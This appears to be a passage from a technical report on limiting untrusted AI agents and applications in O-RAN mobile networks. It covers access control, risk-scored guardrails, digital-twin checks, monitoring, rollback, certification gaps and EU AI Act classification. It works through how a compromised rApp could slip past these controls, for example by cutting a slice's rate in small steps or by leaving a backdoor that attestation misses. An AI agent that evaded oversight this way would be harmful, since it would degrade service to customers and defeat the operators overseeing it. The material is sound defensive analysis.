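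The lack of reported incidents is better evidence against large, sudden failures than against small ones. If an agent cut off millions of phones, customers would notice within minutes and a regulator would probably investigate, as happened after the AT&T and Rogers outages. But an agent could slightly slow service for one group of customers, or unnecessarily shut down a rural cell at night, many times without anyone connecting the problem to the agent.

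## How can an operator limit what an untrusted agent does?

An agent that quietly slows one slice for months does so through permissions the operator gave it. The operator can narrow those permissions, check actions before they reach the network, and keep a way to undo them. Some of these controls take microseconds, while others need minutes of simulation or an engineer's attention, so no operator can apply all of them to every action.

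### Zero trust and least privilege

Under zero trust, an application must prove its identity and its right to act each time it makes a request. Suppose an energy-saving rApp asks the non-real-time RIC for handover records from the whole country. The rApp and the RIC exchange certificates to verify each other, and the rApp presents a short-lived token that lists what it may do. The RIC checks the request against the operator's rules and refuses it, because this rApp may read only cell loads in the northern region.

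An operator can give each application only the access its job requires, a principle known as least privilege. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* recommends restricting which RIC an application may use, which base stations it may reach, and which measurements and settings it may read or change there. The restrictions on measurements and settings are the hardest to write because O-RAN's specifications define hundreds of parameters. Configuring the service quality of a single data connection involves 22 of them.

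The review proposes grouping parameters into tasks, such as collecting a cell's performance metrics. An engineer would grant an application a task, and the application would receive only that task's permissions. This is still a research idea. Permissions also go out of date, because a new version of an xApp may no longer need access that the old one had, and someone has to notice when this happens.

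Least privilege would have prevented most of the data theft in Riggio's scenario of an energy-saving rApp with nationwide access. It is much less effective against an application that misuses access it needs. For example, an rApp that manages slices has to be able to change them.

Riggio estimates that checking each request adds 2 to 10 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for an rApp that acts once a second, but it could use up an entire 10-millisecond control loop. *Zero-Trust Strategies* describes a compromise in which the platform normally relies on stored results from recent checks, and repeats the full check when an application's behaviour changes or the threat level rises. An application that changes slowly enough might never trigger the full check.

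### Comparing permissions with purpose

Least privilege requires someone to work out which permissions each application needs. According to *Security of xApps* (Grottendieck, 2025), an xApp requests permissions when it registers, and the near-real-time RIC grants them without checking whether they suit its purpose. For a master's thesis at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Eric Sabitzer tested an automated check in which a language model reads the xApp's description and requested permissions, then judges whether each permission is necessary. An administrator makes the final decision.

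Sabitzer used seven demonstration xApps from O-RAN SC, both unchanged and with extra permissions added. Some additions were obvious and others were harder to spot, and in some cases Sabitzer also altered the description. Each model judged each of the 28 resulting test cases 100 times. The best detection rate was 81.9 percent, and a false-alarm rate below 0.2 percent was possible. Larger models did much better than smaller ones.

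The 2,800 runs per model are weaker evidence than they seem because they repeat the same 28 cases. The descriptions also came from public project pages, which the models may have seen in training. Commercial vendors write their own descriptions, and a dishonest vendor could describe a purpose broad enough to justify every permission it wants. The method looks more useful against careless requests than dishonest ones. It adds little work for staff, and Grottendieck recommends repeating it after every update, which would help with outdated permissions.

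### Keeping applications apart

An intruder who controls one rApp may try to reach the others on the same platform. These platforms often use Kubernetes, which runs each application in its own container. Riggio points out that Kubernetes by default gives every container a token for contacting the system that manages the containers. In Riggio's scenario, the intruder uses this token to list the neighbouring rApps and contacts them directly, bypassing the platform's access checks.

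The operator can turn the token off and block all traffic between applications except connections it has approved. It can also use Linux security features, such as SELinux, to restrict what each container may do on its host computer.

These protections barely slow the applications down, but they take skilled work to set up. Vendors may not have documented every connection their products need, so the operator may have to watch the traffic for a while before it blocks anything. If it misses a legitimate connection, it will break a working application. Riggio adds that operators' network staff often lack the necessary Linux expertise. Isolation also doesn't stop an rApp from sending harmful policies through the proper interface.

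### Limits on individual actions

For those policies, the operator needs to limit the actions themselves. A Samsung engineer quoted in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* suggests, for example, allowing an agent to modify only one slice, so a bad decision can't spread across the network.

Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, proposes matching the strictness of the check to the risk of the action. Sharma, who works at Ericsson, scores each action with a weighted sum:

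S = scope + action type + 1.5 × service + autonomy + reversibility + 1.5 × pattern

Scope runs from 1 for a single network element to 4 for the whole network. Action type runs from 0 for reading data to 4 for a shutdown, and service runs from 1 for simple sensors to 4 for emergency calls. The other terms run from 0 to 2 and reflect how independently the agent works, how hard the action is to undo, and whether recent actions form a suspicious pattern, such as repeatedly reversing a setting.

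The system logs actions that score below 5 and lets them go ahead. It checks actions that score 5 or higher against fixed limits, such as a maximum of five handover policy changes a minute. If an action scores 9 or higher, an independent validator, which can be another model or a simple rule, also has to judge it.

In Sharma's main example, an rApp switches off a cell because it has no traffic, although no other cell provides emergency coverage in the area. Switching off one cell scores 1 + 3, the emergency service adds 6, and full autonomy adds 2. The total is 12, even if the operator could switch the cell back on immediately. A validator with the rule "never deactivate the last cell serving an emergency slice" would block the action. The rApp's own model might lack that rule even if it were perfectly accurate about traffic.

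The scoring does not guard against spying, because it always gives reading data the lowest risk level. The limit check passes automatically if nobody has set limits for a parameter. The weights are a matter of judgement. Sharma's assessment of which known attacks the design covers is weaker evidence than a trial on live decisions would be.

### Keeping a language model away from the controls

Fixed limits are particularly useful for language models, whose output is hard to predict. Li and colleagues call their system A1gent. Its language-model rApp writes "typed" policies, meaning policies with set fields that accept only certain kinds of value. Suppose an operator asks it to protect one user's connection while relieving a crowded cell. The rApp has to express this as numbers, such as a target speed and the size of each change to a cell's offset. It calculates the offset step, in decibels,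 as

step = 0.5 + w × (1.5 − 0.5)

where w is the weight given to balancing load. For any weight between 0 and 1, the step stays between 0.5 and 1.5 decibels.

Ordinary software then checks the policy's fields and changes any out-of-range value to the nearest permitted limit. For example, the total offset must stay within 6 decibels of zero. Waiting periods prevent the system from moving the same phone again too soon. If the language model doesn't respond in time, a simple formula supplies the values, and the xApps can keep using the last policy they received.

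Three xApps, for user experience, load and energy, propose actions once a second. Another program removes duplicates and resolves conflicts by a fixed order of priority, with energy first in the published version. The system records each policy change's old and new values, source and reason.

The separation is incomplete because, in the published algorithms, the xApps also query the language model for recommendations, and a recommendation alone can lead the energy xApp to propose putting a cell to sleep. The proposal must still pass the fixed limits, including a minimum number of active cells. Safety therefore depends on how well engineers have written those limits, and a minimum number of cells doesn't guarantee that the right ones stay on.

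Li and colleagues compared A1gent with a conventional handover rule in a simulated traffic surge with nine cells and 20 users, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model. During the emergency, the 10th-percentile speed rose from 0.280 to 0.336 Mbps, a gain of 20 percent, while the 90th-percentile speed dropped from 2.230 to 1.080 Mbps. A1gent in effect moved capacity from the best-served users to the worst-served, which is reasonable in an emergency.

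The test measured performance more than safety. It didn't show how well the limits would work if a model kept producing harmful policies. It also didn't compare A1gent with the same xApps using values chosen by an engineer, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed.

### Trials in a digital twin

Unlike a fixed limit, a digital twin lets an operator predict what an action will do under current conditions. A digital twin is a software copy of the network, updated with live measurements. In tests of *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026), however, simulating eight seconds of a network with four cells and six users took about two minutes, far too long for an xApp's decisions.

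OpenTwin therefore runs the full simulation only to make the twin match the network again. For individual actions, it uses a faster model that predicts the result with a margin of error. Suppose a cell's load must stay below 50 percent, and the model predicts that switching off a neighbouring cell will raise it to 44 percent. OpenTwin allows the action if the margin is 5 points, because the highest plausible load is then 49 percent, but blocks it if the margin is 8 points, because the load could reach 52 percent.

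After each action, OpenTwin compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the margin. In simplified form, the rule is

new margin = old margin + γ(e − α)

where e is 1 if the result fell outside the predicted range and 0 if it fell inside. The operator chooses α, the acceptable error rate, and γ controls the size of each adjustment. If α is 0.1, a wrong prediction widens the margin by 0.9γ and a correct one narrows it by 0.1γ. The margin settles where about one prediction in ten is wrong. Because an unsafe action can get through only when the prediction was wrong, this also limits unsafe approvals in the long run.

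Each check took about 7.5 microseconds, but even with α at 0.3, the loosest setting tested, OpenTwin allowed only 47 percent of the safe actions and achieved 40 percent of the possible energy savings. About 92 percent of the actions it allowed proved safe. An operator might accept that rate for small changes in load, but not for switching off a cell that carries emergency calls, where a fixed rule is a better choice.

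Language-model agents usually work slowly enough that an operator can simulate each command before it runs. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026) reports that a check in a simplified digital twin takes 85 milliseconds. The system uses this check only for decisions that can take seconds or minutes. If the check can't finish in time, the system rejects the command and falls back to a safe setting.

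### What people can approve

An engineer might spot a problem that neither the limits nor the twin covers, but engineers cannot approve each action in near-real-time control, however many the operator hires. If an engineer took 30 seconds to review one decision, an xApp that acts every 250 milliseconds would be due to act another 120 times before the review was finished. The xApp also makes 345,600 decisions a day, which would take 360 eight-hour shifts to review at that rate.

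The usual answer is that people should decide what agents may do and leave routine decisions to software. Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung told Fierce Network that operators should set the policies and permissions. Nokia's Oguz Sunay wants human judgement at the "governance and approval layer", not in every routine decision. These companies sell automation, so they benefit from this answer, but the arithmetic supports it.

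A mistake in a preset limit affects every action that relies on it. Engineers' time is probably best spent on changes to the limits and on rare actions that are hard to reverse. In the Rogers outage, an algorithm lowered the upgrade's risk rating after earlier stages had gone well, which is a reason to add risk ratings to the limits that only a person can relax. Sharma's design gives an action a higher score when the agent has more autonomy, so agents with more freedom face stricter checks.

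Sharma would also refer high-risk actions to the operator when no validator is available. Somebody has to decide in advance what happens while an action waits. Keeping the current settings is usually the obvious choice, but during a sudden surge in traffic, that can also cause dropped calls.

### Monitoring and rollback

Some harmful actions will get past all of these checks, so the operator also has to watch what agents do over time. Riggio recommends recording each rApp's requests to the platform, the policies it issues and the computing resources it uses. During a probation period, before the rApp gets its full permissions, software learns what is normal for it and then reports unusual changes. Malicious code can stay inactive during probation, but its activity should stand out once it starts running.

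An rApp that issues one policy a second produces 86,400 records a day. (Riggio gives 864,000 per rApp, but that is the total for the ten rApps in the example.) Choosing the alarm threshold is harder than storing these records. A low threshold can cause so many false alarms that staff stop trusting the system, while a high one lets small manipulations go unnoticed. Riggio's detector also averages the results for separate settings, so it could miss a harmful combination of settings that each look normal on their own.

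Once the operator finds a problem, it can stop the agent and restore the earlier settings. This requires a record of those settings that the agent can't alter. A1gent can give a policy change an expiry time, after which the old value returns automatically. This limits the damage from a mistake that nobody notices, but it also undoes good changes unless the system renews them.

The operator then has to confirm that the restoration worked. Zhang and colleagues found that base-station software in their test network could report success for a command it had never applied. They also found that the same acknowledgement had different meanings in two versions of the E2 protocol. An operator that relies on the acknowledgement alone could believe it had undone a harmful change that was still in effect, so it should also check the network's measurements.

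### How much Riggio's five mitigations cover

Riggio groups the defences against third-party rApps into five mitigations and rates their coverage of the four threats:

| Mitigation | Claimed coverage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and certification | Full for the supply chain; partial for policy manipulation and movement between rApps | Agreeing on who issues certificates; slower releases |
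| Zero-trust access | Full for data removal and movement between rApps | 2–10 ms per request; regular reviews of permissions |
| Monitoring of behaviour | Full for the supply chain, policy manipulation and data removal | Storage; tuning alarms; minutes of delay before detection |
| Isolation | Aimed at movement between rApps | Security expertise; listing permitted connections |
| Binding standards | Supports the other four | Several years of work; platform upgrades |

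Some of the "full" ratings are too generous by Riggio's own definition. Full coverage means that a mitigation addresses the root cause and works without other controls. If it depends on the operator configuring it correctly, the rating should be partial. Zero-trust access works only if the operator has written narrow enough permissions, and monitoring works only if it has a clean record of normal behaviour.

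The rating of monitoring as a defence against data theft is especially doubtful. The intruder in Riggio's own scenario makes no unusual requests to the platform, so only monitoring the rApp's outgoing connections might reveal the theft. Narrower permissions are a stronger defence because they keep the data from reaching the rApp.

### A harmful change that passes the checks

Riggio's example of a 25 percent cut to a slice's guaranteed download rate shows how the controls work together. Suppose a business slice has a guaranteed rate of 100 Mbps, and the platform accepts any value from 20 to 200 Mbps. A compromised rApp lowers the rate to 91 Mbps in the first week, 83 in the second and 75 in the third. The business needs 60 Mbps at quiet times and 90 during the afternoon peak, when the network has no spare capacity. By the third week, it is 15 Mbps short every afternoon.

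The rApp has a valid identity and permission to manage slices, so the access checks pass. Isolation does not help because the rApp never contacts its neighbours. Each policy has the right format and a value within the permitted range. Even a rule against changing the rate by more than 10 percent at a time would allow all three cuts.

A minimum of 90 Mbps, based on the customer's contract, would block the second cut, and so would a 10 percent limit on the total change over a month. Both checks take little computation, but an engineer has to set them for each slice and update them when the contract changes.

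Under Sharma's scoring, each cut would get 9 points if the operator could reverse it immediately: 3 for affecting a slice, 1 for changing a setting, 3 for a broadband service and 2 for full autonomy. That score requires an independent validator, but a legitimate change to the same slice would also score 9, so the score can't identify the harmful one. A validator that checked only the latest cut might approve it, while one that had data on the slice's peak demand should object in the second week.

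A digital twin has the same weakness. If it tests the second cut at three in the morning against current traffic, it will show that 83 Mbps is plenty. If it also tests the cut against a recording of the previous week's busiest hour, it will predict a shortage. An engineer may well approve a small reduction that comes with a plausible forecast, but would be more likely to question a monthly summary showing a total cut of a quarter.

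Monitoring could catch the change if it compares the rApp's policies with those from its probation period. A baseline of only the last ten days would be much less useful, because by the third week it would contain mostly reduced rates. Measuring the customer's actual speed at peak hours would reveal the harm whatever its cause, but only after it had begun.

The operator could then restore the 100 Mbps guarantee within seconds. It would also have to exclude the traffic records from the affected weeks before retraining any forecasting model, so that the model doesn't learn from the reduced rates.

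## What do existing tests and certificates establish?

The rApp in that example could have arrived with a valid signature and passed all the usual security checks. Those checks cover software packages, identities and connections, while other O-RAN tests determine whether products from different vendors can communicate. An operator needs both kinds of test, but neither shows whether an application will make good decisions in a particular network.

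### Is package signing mandatory?

Riggio states that O-RAN's specifications don't require vendors to sign rApp packages, which would leave operators without a reliable way to verify that a package is intact. However, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group lists signing by the vendor, validation by the SMO and a software bill of materials (SBOM) as mandatory.

The wording of the requirements supports the security group. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9 of the alliance's document. It defines "application package" to include xApps and rApps, and its clause on rApps refers to the common rules for packages. Under those rules, the package "shall be signed by the Application Provider" before delivery, and the SMO "shall" verify it on arrival. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a binding requirement.

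Riggio's claim appears to be a mistake. The signing rule could have been dropped by the 2026 edition that Riggio cites, but the security group's list refers to version 14, from February 2026, and still includes signing. According to the O-RAN Alliance, version 15, from July 2026, strengthened the rules against unauthorised installation and failed rollbacks.

The vendor calculates and signs the package's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator recalculates the hash, checks that it matches and adds its own signature. When the application starts, the platform checks both signatures. The package must also be tied to one operator, so a valid vendor signature alone doesn't make it installable on every network.

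Part of Riggio's concern still holds after the correction. O-RAN's rules bind products that claim to comply with them, but they don't physically prevent an operator from accepting an unsigned package from a vendor it knows. The SMO also needs a list of trusted certificate authorities. Riggio points out that the industry has no authority that all operators and rApp vendors recognise, so each operator has to decide whose signatures to accept.

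The SBOM rule is binding too, and it covers patches as well as full releases. The vendor must list each component with its supplier, version and dependencies, to a depth of one level, or two for open-source software. None of the required fields describes training data, so an operator could learn that a package contains version 3.2 of a traffic model without learning which networks the model was trained on.

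### What the security tests cover

ETSI's rules also require the application package to be "certified by the Application Provider". The application provider is the vendor, so the certificate is not independent. ETSI suggests vulnerability scans, analysis of the code, tests of the running program and simulated attacks. The operator must then test the package for known vulnerabilities and report any it finds, and the vendor must fix them.

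ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (2025) turns the requirements into tests. Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues (2026), in *rApp/xApp Attestation*, found that the tests for applications cover onboarding, package signatures, authorisation and secure removal. For example, a tester might change one byte of a signed package and check that the SMO rejects it. A pass is good evidence that the platform would reject a package altered on its way from the vendor.

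Many of the requirements concern features that a product must support, and an operator may not use all of them. For example, the R1 interface "shall support" mutual authentication, in which the rApp and the platform verify each other. A platform with this feature meets the requirement even if the operator leaves the feature off. The 2025 edition is also inconsistent about encryption on R1, since one clause requires the interface to support it and another makes support optional for the platform.

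The near-real-time RIC must also detect and defend against "content-related attacks" over A1, but a test of this requirement could miss the policies that gradually cut a business slice's guaranteed rate. ETSI's accompanying note gives injection attacks and buffer overflows as the most common types of attack. A tester following the note would send malformed messages, and a correctly formatted policy with a harmful number would go through.

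Gajjar and colleagues similarly describe several realistic threats that remain after an application has passed the onboarding checks on its identity, signature and permissions. They note that shared components and outside machine-learning libraries increase the risk.

Most of these checks also happen before the application runs. Alimohammadi and colleagues reviewed eight O-RAN security documents and found no defined procedure for verifying that a running xApp or rApp is still the software the operator approved. They propose attestation, in which the RIC sends the application a challenge and a small program inside the application returns a hash of the application's current state. The RIC compares this with the hash of the approved version. In their prototype on a near-real-time RIC, the exchange took less than 40 milliseconds.

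That is fast enough for a periodic check but too slow to repeat in every 10-millisecond control loop. Attestation could reveal that an intruder had changed the program after installation, but not that the approved version contained a backdoor, because the hashes would match. Models that keep learning are harder to attest, since each change to the weights changes the hash and somebody has to decide which changes to approve.

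In a related proposal, *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* would have the trusted company that signs xApps keep verifying an application's integrity for as long as it is in use, instead of only signing it once. The review also notes that O-RAN's security group recognises the risks of buying rApps but offers no concrete mechanism for validating them.

### Testing centres, certificates and badges

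The alliance's Open Testing and Integration Centres use common procedures to test products, issuing certificates for individual products and badges for products working together. The mobile industry also has an older scheme, the GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS).

| Result | Who tests | Against what | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance certificate | O-RAN testing centre | The specification of an O-RAN interface | One product uses the interface correctly |
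| Interoperability badge | O-RAN testing centre | Interoperability tests for an interface | Two particular products work together across it |
| End-to-end badge | O-RAN testing centre | Tests of a complete system | That system worked under the test conditions |
| Radio unit security certificate | O-RAN testing centre | O-RAN's security scheme for radio units | One radio unit passed selected security tests |
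| NESAS | Independent auditors and laboratories | Rules for the vendor's development process, and security tests for the type of product | The process met the rules and one version of the product passed |

An interoperability badge might cover a radio unit from one company and a distributed unit from another. This helps an operator that wants to mix suppliers, because two companies may implement the same specification differently. But two applications can exchange messages without error and still apply opposite settings.

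Conformance tests for R1 have the same limit. They can check that an rApp registers properly, requests data in the right form and receives a correct reply, but they would not catch the harmful slice policy in Riggio's example, because it is correctly formed.

End-to-end tests come closest to what an operator needs, because they treat the whole system as a black box and measure what it delivers. In July 2026 the alliance extended a test of heavy signalling traffic to cover several cells instead of one, and added a high-speed train to the movement patterns. A system could earn the badge without any third-party applications installed, and the result would then provide no evidence about applications an operator adds later.

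### The security certificate for radio units

In 2025 the O-RAN ALLIANCE set up a security assurance programme with the GSMA, partly because operators wanted outside testers to verify vendors' products. Each of its schemes selects the requirements and tests for one part of the network. Laboratories can also use the schemes under NESAS or the version run by Germany's BSI.

These schemes suit requirements with a clear right answer. One 3GPP test for base stations covers attacks that trick a phone and the network into using weaker security than both support. During certain handovers, the new base station has to report the phone's security capabilities to the core network. A tester can trigger such a handover and check whether the base station's message includes them.

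The first O-RAN scheme, for radio units, appeared in July 2026, along with the procedure for issuing a certificate. The security group had also planned schemes for the distributed unit and the SMO in 2026, but neither was among that month's new documents. Radio units don't host third-party applications, so a certificate under this scheme gives operators little assurance about rApps.

The SMO scheme should matter more, because the SMO contains the non-real-time RIC. It could establish that the platform rejects altered packages and keeps each rApp within its permissions. The certificate would still cover only the platform, not the rApps running on it. The security group's plans for 2026 include no scheme for the near-real-time RIC, for xApps or rApps, or for models. Riggio, writing in the month the radio unit scheme appeared, also found no complete certification framework for third-party rApps.

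Riggio proposes a certification scheme with two tiers. An rApp that can issue A1 policies would need full certification, including code analysis and a trial in an isolated environment, while one that only reads data would get a lighter check. This saves effort but underestimates the risk of spying. In Riggio's own data-theft scenario, the energy-saving rApp did its damage by reading data. An rApp's tier should therefore also depend on how much data it can read.

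Without a common scheme, operators set their own standards. AT&T's first third-party rApp went live after "rigorous testing", according to RCR Wireless' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). Another operator can't tell from that phrase which faults the tests would have caught, though AT&T may well have tested the rApp thoroughly.

The alliance also announced in July that its specifications had reached "Initial", the second-lowest of four stages in a zero-trust maturity model from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The rating applies to the specifications, so a product doesn't get it by using an O-RAN interface.

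### Which AI requirements can a laboratory test?

The 2025 ETSI edition has no section on AI. The security group's 2026 summary lists 14 AI items among its mandatory requirements, including model integrity and "robust AI/ML models". A laboratory could test some of these items much more fully than others.

Integrity and access control are the easiest to test. A tester can alter a model file and see whether the platform loads it, or request the model without permission. Testers can also measure whether a model's energy use and response time leak information to an attacker. For example, they can feed the model different inputs and check whether they can identify each input from the timing.

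Several other items describe how the vendor should build the model: adversarial training, distillation, combining several models, selecting input features and cleaning the training data. A laboratory can rarely confirm from the finished product that the vendor used these methods. It would need the vendor's training records, and perhaps the training data, which the vendor may consider trade secrets.

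Confirming that a vendor used a method also doesn't show that the method worked. In the attacks by Gajjar and colleagues, defensive distillation barely helped, and larger changes to the inputs defeated adversarial training. A vendor could truthfully report using both methods and still deliver a model that is easy to mislead.

Differential privacy, another item on the list, shows why a requirement needs a number. It limits how much a trained model can depend on any single record in its training data. In its simplest form, a training method M satisfies it if

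P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results. With ε at 0.1, adding one person's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε at 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. A requirement for "differential privacy" that leaves ε open would accept both.

The terms "robust" and "explainable" have the same problem. A laboratory could test an energy saver against a rule such as "If every load reading changes by up to 2 percent, the model must not switch off an additional cell in more than one case in 1,000." This rule specifies the disturbance, the harm and the acceptable rate. Somebody would still have to choose the numbers, and they would need to be different for a city with overlapping cells than for a valley with only one cell.

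A requirement to prevent data poisoning is even harder to test. A tester can check for known kinds of bad data, but no set of passed tests proves that a model has no backdoor. The 2025 edition already has a similar requirement outside AI. Security logs must contain "all necessary information to deduce the root cause of a system behaviour", which no laboratory could confirm for every possible behaviour.

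The list also includes "model agility via retraining", meaning that a vendor can retrain a model in response to an attack. This is sensible, but each retraining produces a model that the laboratory hasn't tested.

O-RAN's tests do not yet cover these items. The alliance's description of its July 2026 test specification mentions new tests for encrypted links, certificates, malformed messages and logging, but none for AI models.

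### AI standards from outside O-RAN

ETSI has also written a general security standard for AI, the European Standard EN 304 223, which is listed in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). It followed an initial technical specification, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* reports that the standard covers deep neural networks, including generative AI, in systems meant for real use, and that ETSI wrote it for vendors, integrators and operators.

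An operator could use the standard in a contract to set a minimum level of security for any supplier's model, including the language model inside an rApp. The standard covers every industry in 16 pages, so it can't specify how a controller should treat the last cell in a valley. Its focus on deep neural networks may also leave out simpler controllers, such as an energy saver based on decision trees, which can also leave a village without service.

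TM Forum's work in 2026 on communication between agents has centred on the A2A-T protocol. An agent that complies with the specification should be able to exchange structured tasks with other vendors' agents, and Mavenir reports that its framework complies. The negotiation part of the protocol is more useful as evidence of trustworthiness, because an operator could compare the targets each vendor's agent accepts with the results and learn how often the agent meets them.

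That would build a track record, which compliance alone doesn't provide. A stricter test would give agents from several vendors the same set of faults, including misleading reports from other agents, and count the wrong actions. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever a vendor switched to a different language model.

### Chiu's four assurance levels

Chiu proposes a way for operators to combine three kinds of evidence that vendors can already supply. The first two cover how the vendor develops software and what the package contains. The third is provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who built the package, from what and how.

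| Level | Development | Contents | Provenance and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Informal review | No SBOM required | Unsigned or unverifiable |
| 1 | Documented policy and basic review | SBOM and basic scan | Signed package with fixed version labels |
| 2 | Protected build and release systems | SBOM, approved components and monitoring | Controlled build with verifiable provenance |
| 3 | Separated duties and hardened build machines | SBOM and a process for documenting vulnerabilities or exceptions | Hardened build platform and protection against old versions |

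An application's overall level is the lowest of its three scores. If a vendor reaches level 3 for development and provenance but supplies only a basic SBOM, the application is at level 1. The operator sets a minimum level for each environment, perhaps 1 for a laboratory and 2 for the live network. A checking program then accepts the application, blocks it or refers it to a person.

A vendor that follows O-RAN's rules on signing and SBOMs already meets most of the requirements for level 1. Reaching level 2 matters more, because provenance can expose an attack that a signature misses. Suppose an intruder steals a vendor's signing key and builds a modified xApp on another computer. The signature is valid, but the provenance doesn't match the vendor's approved build system, so the operator blocks the package.

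But if the intruder works inside the approved build system, the provenance may match too. Level 3 makes such a break-in harder but not impossible. A dishonest vendor with excellent procedures could also reach level 3. None of the levels requires evidence about a model's training data or its behavior in a network, so an operator would need a fourth kind of evidence to cover these.

Chiu has evaluated the levels only by working through three scenarios on paper: a tampered update, a malicious software library and an insider who grants excessive permissions. The scenarios show which document an operator would check at each point, but not how many harmful packages the checks would catch, how many good ones they would delay, or whether two reviewers would give the same application the same level. Chiu lists these measurements as future work.

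### Why twelve certificates don't cover the combination

In Riggio's scenario, a national operator has twelve rApps from eight vendors. Even if all twelve had passed every test available for a single application, the operator would have little evidence about what happens when they run together, because each rApp was tested without the other eleven.

Twelve applications form 66 pairs. Testing all the pairs would be a large improvement, but some problems appear only when three applications run together, and twelve applications form 220 groups of three. Suppose three frequency bands cover a village, and a different vendor's energy saver controls each band. Each energy saver switches its band off at night when it forecasts little demand. If the operator tests any two together, the third band stays on and phones keep their service. With all three running, the village can lose coverage completely.

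The results also depend on conditions. Four levels of traffic, three speeds of movement, and a network with or without a failed site make 24 combinations, a modest number for a national network. Testing 66 pairs under all of them takes 1,584 tests. When a vendor updates one application, retesting the 11 pairs that include it takes 264 tests. At an hour each, these would occupy one test network for 11 days.

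If all twelve applications were updated every month, each at a different time, the operator would need 3,168 hours of testing a month. That is more than four test networks could do running day and night, and it doesn't include tests of three applications together. An update to the RIC platform or the base station software could require more testing than an application update, because it may affect all 66 pairs at once.

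Under ETSI's rules, an update has to meet the same security requirements as the original package, so the SMO verifies its signature again and the operator scans it again. The rules don't call for testing the update alongside the operator's other applications.

A more informative certificate would list the conditions under which its results hold. For instance, an energy saver's certificate might list the condition that no other application moves users into a cell within a minute of the energy saver's decision to switch that cell off. An operator planning to run the energy saver alongside a fast load balancer would then see the conflict before installing either. But vendors can list only the assumptions they know about, and a learned controller may depend on patterns its vendor never noticed.

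### Ways to test less and learn more

The operator can avoid some of the repetition by profiling each application separately in a sandbox, as PACIFISTA does. An update then needs 24 new runs instead of 264, but the profiles can miss conflicts that arise only when applications react to each other. A reasonable compromise is to use the profiles to find the riskiest pairs and then run those pairs together.

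Updating applications in batches also reduces testing. If the operator installed all twelve monthly updates on the same day, it would test each pair once instead of twice, which halves the work to 1,584 hours. But urgent security fixes can't wait for the next batch, and when something goes wrong after twelve simultaneous updates, it is harder to tell which one caused it.

Chiu recommends releasing updates in stages, which moves part of the testing into the live network. The operator installs the new version in a few cells, compares them with similar cells running the old version, and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. This exposes the update to real users and to the other applications running in the network, conditions that no laboratory can fully reproduce.

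A small trial can miss faults that would occur every day across a full network. If no fault occurs in n independent observations, the highest fault rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. A hundred cells running for a week give 700 cell-days, so a trial without faults rules out only rates above about 0.43 percent per cell per day. In a network of 10,000 cells, that could still mean 43 faults a day. Neighbouring cells also share weather, events and traffic, so 700 cell-days provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

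The choice of cells matters as much as the number. A trial in a business district would be unlikely to reveal a failure that an energy saver might cause in a seaside resort. The operator should include some cells with no overlapping coverage, but only if a fixed rule stops the application from switching them off. That rule would also have protected the village with three energy savers, even if nobody had tested all three together.

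## What does the law require, and who is liable for an agent's decision?

Whether anyone has a legal duty to stop energy-saving software from switching off a village's last cell depends on the country and how its law classifies the software. In December 2026, the EU, the UK and the US still relied mainly on general laws about AI, cybersecurity and telecom suppliers. Some of these laws exclude suppliers because of their country of origin, while others require evidence about a product or about how the operator manages its risks.

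### When a network controller counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A mobile network can be part of that infrastructure, but it is much harder to say whether an agent that helps run it is a safety component.

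The EU changed the definition in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't qualify, except for any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

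An energy saver is meant to save electricity, which isn't a safety function, but if it wrongly switches off the only cell in a valley, people there may be unable to call an ambulance. Phones can usually make emergency calls over another operator's network, so the danger is greatest where no other network reaches. On a plain reading of the exception, an energy saver that can switch off such a cell is a safety component.

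By contrast, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give software that optimises a network, predicts its load or handles trouble tickets as examples of systems with no direct safety function, and a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of one that has it. The Commission even leaves out a system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid because the link to any harm is indirect, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect the supply.

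According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines require a safety component to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. This test would exclude nearly every controller in a radio network, because a cell that an agent switches off by mistake is still physically intact. However, the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and a court could give more weight to the exception in the regulation.

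TM Forum's *Are telcos ready for the EU AI Act* suggested that network optimisation might count as high-risk. That now looks unlikely for most load balancers and ticket-handling agents. The agent most likely to qualify is an energy-saving one that can shut off an area's only coverage without an independent safeguard. If separate software prevents that shutdown, the agent's failure no longer endangers anyone in the same way. If that software is an AI model, like some of the validators Sharma proposes, it may fit the high-risk definition better than the energy-saving agent does, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

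The draft also requires the operator to be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, so the same agent could be high-risk at one operator and not at another. The directive concerns services that are crucial for society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment (text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2025). McCann FitzGerald adds that operators needn't tell AI vendors about their status and can instead ask for high-risk compliance in procurement documents. Otherwise, a vendor that sells to many operators may not know which rules apply to its product.

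### What the AI Act requires, and from when

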